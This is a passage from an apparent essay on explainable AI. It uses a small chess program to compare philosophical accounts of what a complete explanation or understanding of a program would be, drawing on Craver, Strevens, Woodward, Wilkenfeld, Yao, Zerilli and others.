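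For example, we can deduce the move to a4 from the fact that every other move lets Black take a pawn, or from the full list of 570 totals. The second deduction is tedious, but a valid argument remains valid however many premises it has. Erasmus and his co-authors accept that their thesis allows many bad explanations, including some that produce no understanding. Understanding requires more than having an explanation, but philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Henk de Regt requires an intelligible theory, while Michael Strevens requires a psychological state in which the person "grasps" the explanation.

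In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the thesis is either trivial or false. If an explanation is just the set of causes, known or unknown, every output trivially has one. If it is a true description that somebody can give, he argues that neural networks don't always have one. Many settings of a network's weights would fit the training data equally well, and he thinks nobody can verify which setting produced a given output.

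That argument is weak when the files are public. Training could have produced many different sets of weights, but the file contains only one, and anyone can read it. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has public code and public weights for the neural network it uses to evaluate positions.

Páez's better objection is that the four models explain single events. They can explain the move to a4, but the program as a whole is more like a law than an event, and philosophers have no agreed account of how to explain laws. He adds that a list of weights can't serve as a law either, because Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive model, ruled out laws that merely summarise a finite list of cases. Taken strictly, Hempel's rule would mean no general statement about a system with finitely many inputs is a law, since a long enough list of cases could always replace it. The deductive model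 therefore seems a poor guide to what would explain all of a program's behaviour, even if Erasmus and his co-authors are right about each output.

### Only the details that matter

Perhaps a complete account needs only the relevant details. The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan have tried to say which details are relevant for mechanisms. They start by excluding "phenomenal models", which describe a system's inputs and outputs but nothing about its insides. Siegel and Craver (2023) write in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that describing something differently doesn't explain it. For example, saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue" only repeats that it makes people sleep.

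A list of the chess program's moves in every position would be a phenomenal model. Suppose a second programmer writes a faster version, which abandons a move as soon as any reply brings its score down to or below the best score so far. In the position after e7–e5, this version examines 77 positions instead of 570. It still plays the same move as the original in every position, because an abandoned move could at best tie with an earlier one, and ties go to the move that comes first alphabetically. The list is true of both versions, so it can't explain how either works.

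A mechanistic explanation has to reveal something about the parts and their organisation, but Siegel and Craver deny that it must include every detail or that each added detail improves it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also acknowledges that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that people have good practical reasons to omit details.

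To decide what is relevant, Craver and Kaplan ask why one thing happened rather than another. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, describe a procedure based on this idea, which Kohár and Krickel had worked out earlier. They regard it as an ideal that real research only approximates. We can try it on the question of why the program moved its pawn to a4 rather than its rook from a1 to a2:

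1. Identify the mechanism that produced the pawn move.
2. Identify all the mechanisms that would have produced the rook move.
3. From these, choose the one most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between the two that all the other mechanisms in step 2 share.

One mechanism in step 2 is a program that counts one move further. Its totals would include White taking the bishop, so many moves would tie at 0 and it would play the rook move "a1a2", which comes first alphabetically. A program that gave pawns a value of 0 would also play the rook move, as would one that always played the first legal move in alphabetical order. These programs share only the fact that none of them ranks leaving the pawn on a3 below moving it. So the official answer is that the actual program did rank leaving the pawn there below moving it, which is true but only slightly more informative than saying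 that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

If we compare the program only with versions that use the same piece values and general method, we get a more useful answer, which is that the program stopped counting too soon. What makes an explanation complete therefore depends heavily on which alternatives someone has in mind, and the procedure doesn't specify them.

The best explanation can be an abstract one. Krickel and colleagues discuss research that linked mental decline in Alzheimer's disease to damage in the brain's most highly connected regions. They argue that listing every patient's exact connections wouldn't improve this explanation, because those details vary between patients, while the affected patients share the damage to the highly connected regions.

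Strevens reaches a similar result from the opposite direction. In his account of explanation, we start with a full causal description of an event and remove or blur as much as we can while the description still implies that the event happens. The details that remain are the ones that made the difference. For the move to a4, we remove the electric currents and most of the 570 totals. We keep the rule for scoring moves and the fact that Black could take a pawn after any other move but not after this one.

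Strevens regards the shortened account as the better explanation, while Craver describes many omissions as concessions to practical needs. If they agreed on the question, they would probably keep most of the same details. Much of their disagreement is about whether to call the long account or the short one "complete".

Leaving out a detail can make an explanation more informative. The explanation "the program counts an attacked pawn as lost if a rook protects it" is true in most positions where it applies. Dropping the condition about the rook gives "the program counts an attacked pawn as lost whether or not anything protects it", which applies to many more positions.

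But complete answers to questions of this kind don't fully explain the program. Each answer covers one contrast, and a typical position has 20 or 30 legal moves that the program could have played instead. Someone would still need a way to cover all the positions, as with any other collection of local explanations.

*The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (2022) observes that current accounts don't specify how to tell whether a mechanism is complete. It proposes testing whether a mathematical simulation built from a description of the mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour. For the chess program, we could write new code from our description and compare its moves with the original's. A perfect match would show only that the description was sufficient to produce the moves, since descriptions of the slow and fast versions would both pass.

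### What if things had been different?

James Woodward, a philosopher who studies causation, connects explanation with answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In an example from Siegel and Craver, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The law that relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature helps explain why it pops, even though the law doesn't mention molecules, because it shows what the balloon's volume would have been at other temperatures. The law can't explain why gases obey it.

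By this standard, someone understands the chess program if they can say what it would do in a different position or if a programmer changed part of the code. This is easy to test and doesn't depend on whether the person feels that they understand.

Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward use the same idea to compare explanations. In their view, one generalisation gives a deeper explanation than another if it continues to hold under a wider range of changes to the system. We can see the difference in three statements about the program:

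- After a2–a3 and e7–e5, it moves the pawn to a4.
- It gets an attacked piece out of danger when nothing else is at stake.
- It plays the move with the best worst-case total.

The first statement covers one position. The second would still hold if the attacker were a queen or the protecting pieces were gone. The third holds in every position, and would still hold if someone changed the value of a pawn from 1 to 0. We could use it to work out that, with that change, the program would move its rook to a2.

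Depth in this sense is closely related to coverage, but it includes changes to the system as well as to the input. A list of the program's moves in every position has complete coverage, but it becomes unreliable once someone changes the value of a pawn. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, points to a related preference in Woodward's work for causal relationships that hold despite large changes in background circumstances.

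Depth is harder to measure than coverage. One account is clearly deeper than another if it handles all the same changes and more, but often neither does. For instance, one account might handle any change to the piece values, and another any change to how far ahead the program searches. The idea of depth doesn't determine which of these is deeper.

The what-if standard also has a loophole, because anyone with a copy of the program can answer any question about its moves by running it. If that were enough, people would completely understand every neural network as soon as its developers published the weights. So the standard has to require that a person be able to answer the questions, and we have to decide what aids that person may use.

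*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) calls a system "tractable" if each of its steps is a computable operation, which is true of all software. A system is "intelligible" if an expert can inspect its workings, and "fathomable" if a person can grasp it all at once and work through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time. Zerilli places long lists of rules between simple models, which are fathomable, and deep neural networks, which are only tractable. The chess program belongs with the long lists because its code is easy to read, but few people would work through 570 positions to check its second move.

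### More from less

A person who has learned the program's four steps can, with patience, work out its move in any position. Memorising its moves in a thousand positions would take far more effort, and someone who did so still couldn't answer questions about any other position. Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as compression explains the difference. Roughly, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a mental representation no larger than the other person's.

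This resembles Dennett's test for real patterns, but it concerns what a person can do with a short description as well as whether one exists. ARC's surprise accounting is a related method that scores explanations in bits.

Measuring understanding by compression alone misses the value of working out consequences. Suppose someone who already knows the program's four steps realises that it ignores whether its pieces are protected. This follows from the steps, so it adds no new information, and remembering it takes extra space. But the person can now predict the move to a4 at a glance.

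Wilkenfeld could reply that only the information a person can actually generate counts, and that this person can generate more in the time they have. That seems right, but it makes his account more like the what-if standard, in which the ability matters and a short representation is a means to it.

His account also allows for useful errors. The rule "It runs away from every attack" is very short and often correct, so it may help a casual opponent more than the exact procedure would. But the program won't run away if it can capture a queen instead. A measure of how much useful information someone has can't by itself exclude a rule that is badly wrong in a few positions.

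### Getting closer to an ideal

If every level of understanding leaves something out, complete understanding may be an ideal that people only approach. Christoph Kelp defines maximal understanding of a subject as knowing everything about it and connecting that knowledge as well as possible. People understand the subject better as they get closer to this. When we say someone understands it, we mean they are close enough to maximal understanding to do some task.

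Kareem Khalifa has a similar view. His ideal is a phenomenon's "explanatory nexus", which consists of the correct explanations of the phenomenon and the relations among them. As Erasmus and his co-authors summarise it, people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they grasp its nexus in a way that resembles scientific knowledge.

On these accounts, one person can understand a system better than another even if neither understands it completely. Someone who knows that the program ignores protection understands it better than someone who knows only that it plays badly, and someone who has also read the code understands it better still.

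Other comparisons are harder. A chess program's programmer may know every line of its code but never have played against it, while a regular opponent may know how to trap its queen but not how it scores moves. Which of them is closer to maximal understanding depends on how much each kind of knowledge counts, which the ideal doesn't specify.

The ideal is also extremely hard to reach, even for a program this small. Because the program is deterministic, there is a definite number of moves that Black needs to checkmate it from the start of a game. Maximal understanding would include that number and the answers to countless similar questions about the program's play. Reading the code doesn't reveal these answers, and the program's author may never have considered the questions. If complete understanding required maximal understanding, nobody would completely understand a few pages of code they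 wrote themselves.

### Enough for whom?

Pragmatists avoid this conclusion by asking what the explanation is for. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson defend a view they call explanatory pragmatism, which treats an explanation as an act of communication. It succeeds if it gives a particular audience the understanding they need for their purposes. A beginner who wants to practise against the chess program needs different information from a programmer who wants to improve it, and each could have everything they need without knowing what the other knows.

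Yao divides the requests people make about AI systems into four types. Some people want to know how the mechanism works, for example how the chess program totals the pieces. Some want a particular output made understandable, such as why the program moved the pawn to a4. Others want generalisations about how the system will behave, such as how the program reacts to attacks. Others want to know whether anyone should use the system in a given setting, for example whether a school should use the chess program to teach children.

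Yao argues that none of these explanations can replace the others. More detail isn't always better, since we don't need to follow the electrons in a processor to explain what a program does. If Yao is right, no single account could be complete for everyone, though someone could still collect accounts of all four types.

Zerilli defends using incomplete explanations to judge whether an automated decision is justified. People already explain human decisions by citing beliefs and desires. For example, we might say that a judge gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful, without describing her brain. Zerilli argues that an explanation of a machine's decision will often be good enough if it has roughly this form and tracks what the machine does, even if it is incomplete or doesn't describe the calculation accurately. He allows that some purposes require more.

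His argument builds on Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. We assume it wants to win and knows the rules, rank its 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst, and expect it to choose one of the top four or so. This can be far quicker than studying the code.

The strategy fails on the small chess program's first move. Few players would rank a2–a3 among White's four best first moves, or a3–a4 among the best second moves. We can correct the second prediction by saying that the program wants to keep its pieces and believes that any piece the opponent can capture is lost. But no belief or desire about chess explains the first move, because the program chose it by alphabetical order. An explanation that treats the program as a player has to omit the alphabetical rule or invent a reason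 for the move.

Páez would make understanding the goal instead of explanation, and would measure it by how successfully a person uses the system. A simplified model of the system would then only have to be "true enough". A chess teacher who knows that the program moves its pieces away from attacks could use it to show pupils how to chase pieces around the board, and wouldn't need to know about the alphabetical rule.

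If an explanation only had to satisfy its audience, however, a false one could succeed. A beginner might be satisfied to hear that the program moved its pawn to a4 to prepare an attack, although nothing in the code plans attacks. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) discusses the philosopher Wesley Salmon's charge that a purely pragmatic theory can't include objective facts about what is relevant to what. Salmon suggested that Railton's ideal text could supply them.

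On that combined view, the facts about the program determine which answers are true, and a person's purposes determine which of those answers they need. Railton similarly expects people who could produce any part of the ideal text to tailor what they say to the occasion. Pragmatists and defenders of an ideal text can therefore agree about most of the explanations people actually give, whatever they call the text.

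### When the standards give different verdicts

Other disagreements affect what researchers should try to produce. The slow and fast versions of the chess program are one example. Suppose someone can state the correct move in every position by following the four steps, but doesn't know that the program is the fast version. They have succeeded completely if the test is whether they can predict its moves, but Craver and Kaplan would say they haven't yet explained how it works. A programmer who wants to make the program count further ahead would care which version it is, because the two would slow down by very different amounts.

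Whether a system is completely understood also depends on whether a person has to grasp the explanation. A research team could give engineers software that correctly answers any what-if question about a network. That might satisfy Railton's demand that people be able to produce any part of the ideal explanatory text, at least for questions about particular outputs. It would do little to satisfy someone who thinks a person must grasp the explanation.

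The largest difference is over how many inputs an explanation has to cover. Pragmatists think this depends on the question, and the teacher's question doesn't concern every position. But some practical questions do concern every input, such as whether a system ever does a certain thing. An explanation that is wrong about even one input can give the wrong answer to such a question.

Questions like this are sometimes easy to answer. The chess program never makes an illegal move, because it chooses only from the list of legal ones. It always gives checkmate when it can do so in one move, because checkmate scores 1,000 and no collection of pieces is worth more than 103. Each of these short arguments covers more than 10⁴⁰ positions. The program sometimes allows a checkmate that it could have prevented, because after Black's reply it only counts pieces.

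A harder question is whether protecting a piece ever changes whether the program counts it as lost. Someone who knew the code well might say this happens in only two cases. In the first, the attacker is the enemy king, which can't legally capture a protected piece. In the second, the protecting piece prevents the capture by giving check or by pinning the attacker so that it can't move without exposing its own king.

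That answer is wrong in a few positions because of *en passant*, a rule that lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just moved two squares as if it had moved only one. Suppose White has a rook on h4 and a pawn on e2, Black has a king on a4 and a pawn on d4, and the rest of the fourth row is empty. White moves the pawn from e2 to e4, where the rook protects it. Capturing it *en passant* would remove both pawns from the row and expose Black's king to the rook, so the capture is illegal. The attacker isn't a king, the rook isn't giving check, and Black's pawn isn't pinned, because White's pawn also stands between the rook and the king. But if the rook weren't there, Black could take the pawn.
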